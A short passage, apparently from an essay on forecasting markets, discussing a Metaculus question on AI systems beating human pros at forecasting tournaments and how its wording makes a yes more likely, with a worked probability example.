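At the other extreme, Metaculus' *Will any AI system beat a team of human pros*, a question about forecasting tournaments before 2030, stood at 98% in July 2026 with 207 forecasters. Bots have been improving, but the wording also makes a yes more likely, because one victory in any tournament is enough, whereas the bridge question gives each program one match. An AI with a 40% chance of beating the pros in each of six independent tournaments would do so at least once with probability 1 − 0.6⁶ ≈ 95%.
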